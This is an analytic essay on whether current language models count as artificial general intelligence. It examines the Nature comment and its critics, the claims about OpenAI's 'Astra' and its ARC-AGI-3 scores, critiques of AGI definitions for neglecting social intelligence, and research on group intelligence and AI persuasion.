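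Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. The authors think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we demand of a person.

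Judging machines and people by the same evidence can mislead, because the same behavior can be evidence of different things in each. People who can win a mathematics medal can nearly always remember the day before, and can usually tell when a friend is upset. Winning a medal is much weaker evidence that a model has either ability. The tiers therefore work well for deciding whether a model is good at conversation and mathematics, but less well for deciding whether it can do almost everything else that people do.

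The authors also say that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every field, thinking as humans do or surpassing them. Chen says that no individual human knows everything, and that current models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do.

But the best-known results don't all come from one model. In a 2025 Turing test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, cites the gold-medal performance of an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Results from different models don't show that any one of them is generally intelligent. This may matter little here, because the leading models have similar strengths and at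 least one of them probably reached both tiers by itself.

### Agency and the Oracle of Delphi

The paper accepts that models don't set their own goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But it argues that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compares a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

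Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that distinguishing autonomy from intelligence isn't enough, because it's plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation. A commenter on Leiter Reports makes a stronger argument. In an unfamiliar situation nobody has set the task in advance, so someone has to work out what is worth doing. If the system can't, the *general* intelligence belongs to the person who decides what to ask it. The commenter adds that the Greeks believed the oracle had divine purposes, so it was choosing to wait for questions.

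The oracle example shows that an intelligent being need not speak first. A retired surgeon who gives advice only when asked is as intelligent as she was before. But she could still decide to call an ambulance if a neighbor collapsed. The objection is therefore strong if models *cannot* form goals, and weaker if they can but don't.

Another commenter on Leiter Reports offers some evidence that models can form their own goals, citing research in which they set themselves subgoals, keep track of which ones they have met and backtrack when an approach fails. Companies also have a reason to discourage models from forming their own goals, since customers want predictable products. Models may therefore wait for instructions partly because their developers chose that behavior.

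Keeping a goal for months is harder than forming one, and the oracle helps show why. It was an office that a succession of priestesses held over several centuries. A visitor who came back after 20 years might have received an equally good answer from a priestess who had never heard of him. That would have been fine for a new question, but not if he wanted to know how the oracle's earlier advice fitted with what had happened since. So good answers don't require one lasting agent, as long as the work consists of separate questions.

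### Stephen Hawking's body

The authors answer the objection that intelligence requires a body with three examples. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his intelligence was undiminished. The authors conclude that requiring a body is an anthropocentric bias.

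Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that this fits badly with their definition. If AGI must do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, then humans are the standard, and it is odd to call a critic biased for naming something humans do. The alien might be intelligent without being an AGI. One possible reply is that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, though learning to drive suggests that controlling one's movements can take thought.

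Conner objects that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions. He also thinks the real reason to require a body is that general intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings. That reason counts less against a coding agent, which gets plenty of feedback, such as when its program crashes.

Hawking's case still supports the claim about movement, since he lost almost all of it and went on doing physics. But he kept his memory, character and working relationships, so his example gives no reason to think that a general intelligence could do without those.

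### The self and the amnesia argument

Daily Nous lists the lack of a sense of self among the objections that the authors answer. We can test such an objection by finding a person who lacks the same thing and asking whether we would call them unintelligent. David Duffy applies this test to memory in the comments on Daily Nous, comparing models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs the ability to form new memories. He doesn't think that such deficits stop someone from being generally intelligent.

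Hendrycks and colleagues also compared models to people with amnesia, but concluded that a system without long-term memory falls short of AGI. The two conclusions can both be right if one is about whether a system is intelligent and the other is about which tasks it can do. A woman who develops amnesia at 60 may still follow an argument and make good jokes, and it would be wrong and cruel to say that she is no longer intelligent. But she couldn't preside over a two-week trial or supervise a student's thesis. The Nature comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, so either she lacks it or "almost all" leaves out most tasks that take people more than a day.

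The comparison also makes models seem more like the patient than they are. She usually remembers much of her life before the illness, and her family can still tell who she is, whereas a model has no earlier life and thousands of copies of it may be running at once.

A model that has no memory of yesterday could still have a sense of self, but what models say about themselves is poor evidence of whether they do. A commenter on Leiter Reports notes that developers have trained models to deny being conscious, so their denials are weak evidence. A model's claim to have a self is also weak evidence, because the model learned to talk from people who have one.

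### What "an LLM" refers to

A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that the Nature comment skips a basic requirement: there must be an individual thing that is intelligent. The activity on a company's servers is a long string of electrical events. The company divides it into products called GPT-4 and GPT-5, and users treat each conversation as an encounter with someone. The commenter sees no physical reason to separate one model from the next, or one user's conversation from another's, as there is for counting two dogs as two animals.

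Somebody replied that they had been assuming that LLMs exist now and did not in 1926. This is a fair reply to the claim about models, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 have different weights, and an engineer could tell the two files apart without relying on their product names.

The claim about conversations is harder to dismiss. We can judge what a particular set of weights can do without knowing how many agents there are, so the Nature comment's argument about ability still holds. But a customer might want to know whether the system that gave her bad advice yesterday is the one apologizing today. The weights alone can't answer this, because the same weights were advising thousands of other people. The difficulty also affects its authors' remark, quoted by Daily Nous, that humans are "no longer alone" in having general intelligence, since they don't say how many others have it.

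### Mimicry, understanding and reliability

Most of the published replies concern whether good answers are evidence of intelligence. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an old counterexample, a table large enough to list a suitable reply to every possible message. Nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks we are right to infer intelligence from a person's behavior because we know the person has a brain like ours and no hidden table.

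Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes a similar objection to the definition. He thinks it is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is so broad that a mere simulation would meet it, as pyrite would count as gold if gold were defined as any yellow metal. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding the symbols' meaning.

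Vannacci's letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), argued that the case for AGI's arrival rests on wrongly treating people and models as comparable black boxes. In his view, we know that models work by statistical training to predict the next piece of text, and this explains their behavior without any appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want behavior that the known mechanism can't fully account for. This standard seems impossible to meet, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. And if neuroscientists one day explained every human thought in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

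These arguments don't depend on persistent identity, individuality or social competence. In Feser's view, a machine with perfect social skills and a lifelong memory could still be a simulation. The reply in *Turing cycles* (2026) leaves more room for these traits. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the Nature comment's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

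The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, raised a problem that does involve social competence. He says models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions. Judges don't always write down their real reasons, which may include their politics or views on economic policy. One commenter replied that this makes models ignorant but not unintelligent. Another thought models could learn such things by trial and error in simulated disputes. Both may be right, but a lawyer who has to predict a judge's ruling needs to know the reasons the judge leaves out, and many lawyers learn these by spending time around courts.

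In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object mainly on grounds of reliability. They argue that companies often train models on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, and that performance then drops in situations only modestly different from the test. They also describe a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while models gave confident verdicts.

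The Nature comment answers complaints about errors by saying that humans also have false memories and biases. A reader of Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which subjects she is weak on, and that her mistakes would probably be in those subjects. The reader thinks a model's mistakes are much harder to predict. If so, part of the reliability problem is a poor self-model, and a self-model is one part of persistent identity.

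Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long-term reasoning, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. They also say that the original definitions of AGI required autonomous, goal-directed behavior. That description fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition well, since their definition mentions autonomous self-control. It fits Gubrud's less well, since he wanted machines to do only what the factory or the army needed.

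### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

Brockman ended a press briefing on September 3, 2026, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he suggested that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Brockman softened the claim when reporters pressed him. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did.

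Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman himself told an interviewer that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined never came, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*.

Huang posted three words, "AGI has arrived", on September 6. He had made the same claim earlier in the year on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he did define AGI. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

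Much of the difference between Huang's two examples, a hit app and Nvidia, is in persistent identity and social competence. A hit app takes a good idea and some code, while building Nvidia took more than 30 years of hiring engineers, negotiating with suppliers and keeping customers, by people who remembered what they had promised one another. If Huang meant the same thing by AGI in September, his claim could be true even if Astra had little persistent identity or social competence.

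Goldstuck suggested a better demonstration than benchmark scores. OpenAI could have given Astra the launch documents and let it hold the briefing. Astra would have had to deal with skeptical reporters, answer questions about its own limits and remember at the end what it had said at the beginning. An hour in front of the press would have tested more social competence than anything OpenAI had reported, though not whether Astra could keep a promise until the following month.

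### Two scores for one model

Much of the argument about Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into a game it has never seen, without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four things the games test: exploring, modeling how the environment works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and let Astra carry forward notes that it selected. It scored 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI. According to Diario TI, the adapter also preserved Astra's internal reasoning state between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could keep working. The notes remain under the standard test, so Business Standard exaggerates when it writes that the test strips out the model's memory after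 every move.

Suppose you are in an escape room, and every few minutes you forget everything except what you have written on a notepad. You wrote that the red door is locked, but not that the scratches on the blue key looked interesting, because you didn't yet know whether they mattered. When you next pick up the notepad, you have lost that suspicion. With the adapter, Astra could also keep half-formed ideas like this.

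The preserved reasoning may not explain the whole 37-point gap, because the adapter also changed how Astra handled long histories. Diario TI reports that the two runs also differed in reasoning effort, with the best standard score coming from the maximum level and the adapter score from a level called "high". But that difference is unlikely to have caused the gap, since more effort would normally help.

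Critics treated the higher score as inflated, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But the people who played these games kept their train of thought from one move to the next, so playing with the adapter is arguably closer to how humans play. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Anyone who scores whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, can accept 99.9% as long as they credit it to Astra and the adapter together. Customers may be using a different system. According to Diario TI, OpenAI warns that its results come from research set-ups or its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may behave differently.

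Continuity of state is thus part of what ARC-AGI-3 measures, although ARC Prize's list of four abilities doesn't include memory. The benchmark grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. In a game of many moves, a player who keeps losing her train of thought will learn less from each move. In this report's terms, the games imply memory for the length of a game.

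They don't test whether the same agent is playing. The harness preserves information, which an engineer could save halfway through a game and load into a second copy of Astra to finish it. The score should be no different. If she loaded it into two copies and both finished, the results would look like two ordinary games by Astra. The memory also doesn't have to last until the next day, so a system could score 99.9% and retain no record a week later of having played.

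The games also include no people who could take offense or change their minds about a deal. ARC Prize describes the games as closed, deterministic environments that don't capture the complexity of the real world. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organization had ever tested. But ARC Prize also said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

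### The AGI Society's comparison

Since neither Brockman nor Huang proposed a test, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. In its September 10 assessment, the society wrote that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Its comparison ranges from Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI-3, robotics and self-driving cars.

The comparison table begins with the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. For both, the AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. This is reasonable evidence that Astra can hold a conversation, since a newer model is unlikely to be much worse at it. But the imitation game also depends on how a model tends to behave, and a newer model might be more willing to admit that it is a machine.

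Diario TI explains that the review separates direct results for Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is an AGI. Diario TI adds that Astra hasn't failed to show an ability if nobody has tested it.

Some of the tests that the AGI Society names involve social life or persistence, notably the imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. These tests are slow and expensive to run properly. OpenAI's published results for Astra come from tasks such as solving mathematics problems, using office software and programming, which testers can repeat many times without anyone spending long periods with the machine.

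None of these tests is specifically about individuality, and copies of a model could share the work even in the robot student test.

The published results are also weak evidence of whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Goldstuck gives the previous model's scores as 53.6% and 18.1%, so progress was rapid, especially on the second test. But these scores measure the share of tasks completed, and OpenAI's charter requires a comparison with people across most economically valuable work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

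### The objections to the Astra claims

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The objection concerns the burden of proof and would apply equally to a claim that Astra had excellent social skills.

Marcus's own standard comes from a bet he made in 2024 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten very different tasks. The AGI Society reports that they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. In remarks on Astra reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that no AI had completed any of the ten, as far as he knew. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to Astra to enthusiasts but not skeptics, which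 makes first impressions less reliable.

His older objections are mostly about reliability. R&D World reports a lecture in which he described models that mislabeled the parts of an elephant and drew five hands when someone asked for three. Those examples predate Astra, so they aren't evidence about it. A model could also stop making such mistakes and still not retain information about its users from one day to the next.

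Other researchers doubted Astra's generality for different reasons. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one very specific part of AGI, and that there may never be a single test for all of it. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do. Against that last objection, the Nature comment argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

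Musser also spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived several years ago. He separates generality from the level of intelligence. He considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do almost anything. A calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. By his definition, AGI existed years before the September announcements. The definition is also easy to meet, since a system can be general in this sense and still perform badly at many of the tasks people give it, including negotiating and remembering who they are.

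Forrester, a research and advisory firm, took a position between these, classing Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI based on its learning, collaboration and tool building. Forrester is unusual among those who judged Astra in including a social capacity, collaboration. According to Diario TI, its analysts concede that Astra retains what it learns only within a single session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. A new employee with these limits might be considered promising, but would be unlikely to keep the job if she still couldn't work with colleagues or remember what they had taught her after a year.

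## The criticism that definitions leave out the social side of intelligence

Critics who say that definitions of AGI leave out the social side of intelligence can mean two things. Some mean that the definitions omit social skills, such as cooperating and negotiating. Others mean that they leave out society's role in deciding what counts as intelligent. Adding social skills to a definition would address the first criticism but not the second, because the definition would still leave out how those skills came to count as intelligence.

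Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) give the fullest version of the criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They focus mainly on who decides how AGI is defined, although their taxonomy of definitions also covers how researchers test social abilities.

### The choices behind a definition

They start from the idea that intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another. A doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing his body and also saying that it is in a good state. Similarly, calling someone intelligent implies that her abilities are worth having. Anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, and defining AGI also involves deciding which machines are worth building.

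Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare definitions by the choices behind them. One of their recurring examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares machines with humanity as a whole as well as with individual people. Their summary covers eight choices:

| Choice | How the definitions differ |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | The coffee test requires them, but Google DeepMind's levels don't. |
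| Measurement | Morris and colleagues want something that testers can measure. Bostrom's comparison with all of humanity is very hard to measure. |
| Process or outcome | Some definitions require human-like processes or consciousness. Others consider only what a system achieves. |
| Social setting | Most tests examine one system by itself. A few accounts consider groups, or agents that interact. |
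| Goals | Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, not whether the goals are worth achieving. |
| Tasks | Some researchers stress language, and others stress logic and mathematics. |
| Generality | Most definitions require broad ability, but Bostrom's account doesn't. |
| Human test scores | A few researchers look for a machine equivalent of *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from people's test scores. |

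The critics accept that these choices reflect values, but they object that researchers often present the choices as technical. OpenAI's charter, for example, treats unpaid work as less important than paid work. The critics also discuss a test from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar that requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. That test would count money made by fraud but give no credit for skill at caring for patients.

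A less obvious choice is whether a definition of intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and by Legg and Hutter's measure it could be extremely intelligent. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that intelligence could also include this kind of judgment. If a council asked for a bridge to an uninhabited island, an intelligent engineer would probably ask why. The worry is that leaving this judgment out will lead researchers to build machines that never question their instructions.

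It is hard to know how much definitions influence what people build. As evidence that they affect funding, the paper cites a researcher who knew of no grant offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. But funders could have had many other reasons not to offer one.

The paper's criticism of individualism has two parts. The first is about whether a firm or a country can be intelligent, as well as a person or a machine. The second is about whether a system is tested alone or among other agents. According to the paper, Google DeepMind's levels and Chollet's definition measure only individuals. Yet Morris and colleagues wanted a test of AGI to cover interpersonal intelligence. A definition can therefore include social skills and still be "unsocial" in this sense, for instance if the system demonstrates its theory of mind by answering written questions on its own.

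As an alternative, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe B. Attard-Frost's proposal to study how people and machines use intelligence around others, as a biologist might study cells in a living body instead of a dish. They concede that this could make it harder to compare systems from different settings. But they think many harmful surprises from AI occur because developers tested it without the people it would meet. Anthropic's shop is a small example, since only real customers revealed how easily Claudius gave in to requests for discounts.

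### Who decides what counts as intelligent

If choosing a definition means choosing values, technical skill alone doesn't qualify anyone to do it. *Unsocial Intelligence* supports this with the principle of inductive risk from the philosophy of science. Under this principle, the more harm a mistaken claim could do, the more evidence we should demand before accepting it. Definitions of AGI could affect nearly everyone, so the paper concludes that social and political values should openly influence which ones we accept. Most definitions come from people with power over AI's future, and the people AI is most likely to harm have little say.

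Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that publishing the reasons for a definition wouldn't be enough. They draw a comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed nations. Readers who don't understand carbon accounting can't work out how the summary would differ under other values, however open its writers are. They suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every question.

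Their political argument ends with the philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a kind of social intelligence, a way for a society to identify its problems and correct its mistakes. One of their examples is the community groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but the groups often allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. This made the groups less fair and less effective. A computer that calculated the best plan from the members' answers would have efficiently solved the wrong problem, because many of the women who used the forests weren't members.

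The forest example shows that excluded people may know something the experts don't. It is less clear what they would add to a definition of AGI, but they might have a better idea of which parts of a job matter. For example, OpenAI's GDPval excluded conversations between a nurse and a patient. A panel of nurses and patients might have insisted that any claim about nursing include those conversations.

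A later paper with a larger group of authors, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, goes further and argues that AI research should give up AGI as its guiding goal. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People who use the same word think they agree about goals when they don't.
- Vague goals make scientific claims hard to refute.
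- Researchers present political choices as purely technical, as with universal intelligence.
- Money or luck determines which goals people adopt.
- Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- Communities, other academic disciplines and researchers without huge computers have little influence.

The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, ranging from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. It recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. Adding empathy to a definition of AGI wouldn't satisfy these critics, and might make things worse in their view, because a more appealing definition could attract more people to a single goal.

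They consider the view that better definitions could avoid the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They admit they can't rule out a definition that works. But they think AGI appeals mainly because it offers one grand aim, which conflicts with having many, and that the word will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it.

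One answer to both papers is that a measure doesn't have to settle political questions. Two doctors can disagree about which patient should get a kidney and still agree on how to measure kidney function. Similarly, people who disagree about whether anyone should build AGI could use the same scale to describe what current systems can do. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls this a "deflationary" approach and objects that the best scale for tracking progress may not be the best one for judging risk. It also cites research suggesting that the levels of driving automation, which look purely descriptive, promoted one vision of the future of transport.

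The kidney comparison shows that a measure can be useful before everyone agrees about politics. It doesn't resolve the complaint about who chooses the measure, because doctors agree on what kidneys are for, and there is no similar agreement about intelligence. The complaint matters most when something depends on the result. A laboratory can use any scale for its own research, but OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and it reportedly agreed on its profit threshold with Microsoft alone.

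However, a fairer process wouldn't guarantee a better definition. A citizens' assembly could also leave out negotiation, or vote for a list of requirements so long that no system or person would meet them all.

### Whether general intelligence comes from social life

Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers argue that social interaction is the source of general intelligence, so definitions shouldn't list it as one more skill. In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2021) call it the "dark matter" of AI, meaning something important that researchers have mostly overlooked. They hold that children develop theory of mind and the ability to explain their own behavior by interacting with others, rather than being born with these abilities. They object to AI research that treats social behavior as a side effect of individual intelligence.

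Much of their evidence comes from animals. Red squirrels learned to open hickory nuts more easily by watching experienced squirrels than by trial and error. Most chimpanzees in a group with a trained expert mastered a new way of getting food, while none did in a group without one. They also report that how well children with cochlear implants learn language depends heavily on how their parents talk to them in the first years after the operation.

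These findings are good evidence that animals and children learn particular skills from others. They are much weaker evidence that general intelligence depends on social life, because a squirrel that learns to open a nut has gained only one skill. The 2012 roadmap had already partly accounted for this idea with its Vygotsky axis.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed argument, based on where a learner gets its data. AI systems have improved by training on more data, but a fixed collection limits what they can learn. A system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. A system can produce new data by acting and seeing what happens, but a lone agent in a small, unchanging world soon finds a routine and stops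 learning anything new.

Other agents can prevent this because they keep changing the problem. As cheetahs got faster, their prey had to get faster too, which put more pressure on the cheetahs. In games, a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would lose every time and never discover what works. Two beginners can beat each other, and when one improves, the other has something new to learn.

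Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that competition isn't enough. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players eventually run out of new strategies. Copying successful neighbors can also discourage invention, because copying takes less effort. The researchers think humans escaped these limits through language and culture, which let each generation build on the last, and that AI systems may need a similar combination of competition, relationships and shared culture. No AI system had achieved this when they wrote, so their argument is a research proposal with some encouraging partial results.

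The critics' biological evidence also shows that when the members of a group become very dependent on one another, each member often becomes simpler. Some social insects, for example, have specialized castes with smaller brains. Social life can therefore make a group more capable while making its members less capable, so it is a poor model for anyone who wants a single machine with all the abilities of a person.

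A defender of the existing definitions can reply that we can define intelligence apart from its origins. A woman who learned arithmetic from her mother could still add if she were alone on a desert island. *Unsocial Intelligence* itself says in a footnote that it is an empirical question whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results, and that a definition shouldn't settle it in advance. The same applies to whether a machine needs a human-like upbringing.

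This seems to me a place where the critics' own theory weakens their complaint.

If general intelligence can't arise without social interaction, every system that meets the definition will have had some, so the definition doesn't need to mention it, just as a definition that requires writing good contracts doesn't need to mention spelling. The omission would matter only if a system could meet the definition without a social history but lack something important, such as the ability to keep inventing. The theories of Bolotta and Dumas and of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are therefore more useful as predictions about how to build AGI than as objections to how people define it.

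### Whether intelligence belongs to individuals

Another argument is that a single person or machine is the wrong thing to measure. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. For example, they say a Sumerian system of grain accounts was, in practical terms, more intelligent than the scribe who kept the accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy.

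They also see groups inside single models. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate while working on a problem, with different perspectives that question and correct one another. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. Models also debated more in this way when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

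This is evidence that arguing with oneself helps with reasoning, but not that the reasoner is a group. One person can list the reasons for and against moving to Leeds and change her mind as she does so.

The point about human scale is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with one well-educated adult, but educated adults do much of their best work with other people. A machine could outperform each member of a hospital's staff individually and still do worse than the hospital. Someone who hears that AI has reached "human level" might wrongly infer that it can replace the whole institution. A definition can avoid this mistake by stating whether it compares the machine with a person or an organization. The criticism therefore calls for a clearer definition, but it doesn't show that individuals lack intelligence.

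Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, has a more radical objection. He says AI researchers often treat intelligence as something that first exists in an isolated unit, then try to make it social by connecting many units. He thinks this gets the order backwards, because understanding, judgment and responsibility are possible only within practices that people already share.

His argument depends on what it means to make a claim. When a surveyor signs a report that a house is safe, she takes on a commitment. Others can ask for her reasons, and if the roof falls in she has to answer for it. A language model can write the same report word for word, but a person has to decide whether to rely on it and take the blame if it is wrong. Fenoglio says that greater ability wouldn't change this, because the model would still lack a position among people who hold one another to account. He leaves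 open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no test could refute this view, because he deliberately makes the criterion independent of behavior. That makes it a weak objection to definitions based on ability. A surgeon who flees a war doesn't become less skilled when her new country refuses to recognize her license. Fenoglio also uses the fact that airplanes fly without copying birds to show that machines and people are different kinds of thing, but it equally suggests that we can define an ability without requiring that it work the way it does in humans.

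His argument still limits what we can infer from the claim that a system is AGI. People who hear that a system can do a surveyor's job may assume that it can also take responsibility for the result. A definition that covers only ability doesn't support that inference, and the difference would matter to a buyer whose roof collapsed.

### Whether social skill helps groups succeed

Leaving social skill out of a definition matters more if social skill affects what people achieve. The best-known evidence that it has a large effect is a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues, which Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) review in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. The study gave 192 groups of three to five people a range of tasks, including thinking of uses for a brick, solving pattern puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task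 tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which Woolley's team called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% to 44% of the differences in performance.

The factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with the average intelligence of a group's members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns roughly equally. Groups with more women also did better, but differences in reading emotions explained this. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with correlations of 0.52 for a computer game of checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design problem.

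*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* repeated the study with new tasks. A single factor explained 49% of the differences among groups that met face to face and 41% among groups that communicated only by text. In both settings, members' scores on a test of judging emotions from people's eyes predicted how well the group did. Members of the text groups couldn't see one another's eyes, so the test may measure a broader understanding of other people. But Blanchard and colleagues note that it partly measures vocabulary, which would help in a group that communicates by text.

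Other researchers have had much less success. According to the same review, Credé and Howardson reanalyzed data from six studies and found that the factor explained little of the variation in performance. Bates and Gupta found that individual intelligence explained much of the variation, and that reading emotions, taking equal turns and the share of women had no significant relationship with performance. *High-performing teams* also reports no significant link between performance and any of these three. It cites meta-analyses in which a group's performance correlated at 0.31 with its members' average intelligence and at 0.14 with their average conscientiousness.

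The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A later analysis found the single factor only for well-structured tasks, which have one correct answer. Blanchard and colleagues studied pairs of people doing such tasks, and their full title attributes success to equal parts ability and confidence "plus a pinch of social sensitivity".

This evidence doesn't support the claim that social skill matters more than reasoning to how well a group performs, but it doesn't show that a machine could do without social skill either. Most of the people in the studies presumably had ordinary social skills, so the studies compared groups that were somewhat better or worse at reading emotions. They didn't include anyone who was unable to notice disagreement. When a puzzle has one right answer, the cleverest member can explain it to the others, but a family can't decide who will look after their grandfather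 that way.

### Persuasion, cooperation and negotiation

AI systems are already better than experts at one social skill, persuading people by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

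The table gives the change in agreement compared with a neutral chat, in percentage points. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned and practiced against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
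| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

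Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, it no longer beat the coached debaters. It still matched them, which is impressive because they are some of the best in the world.

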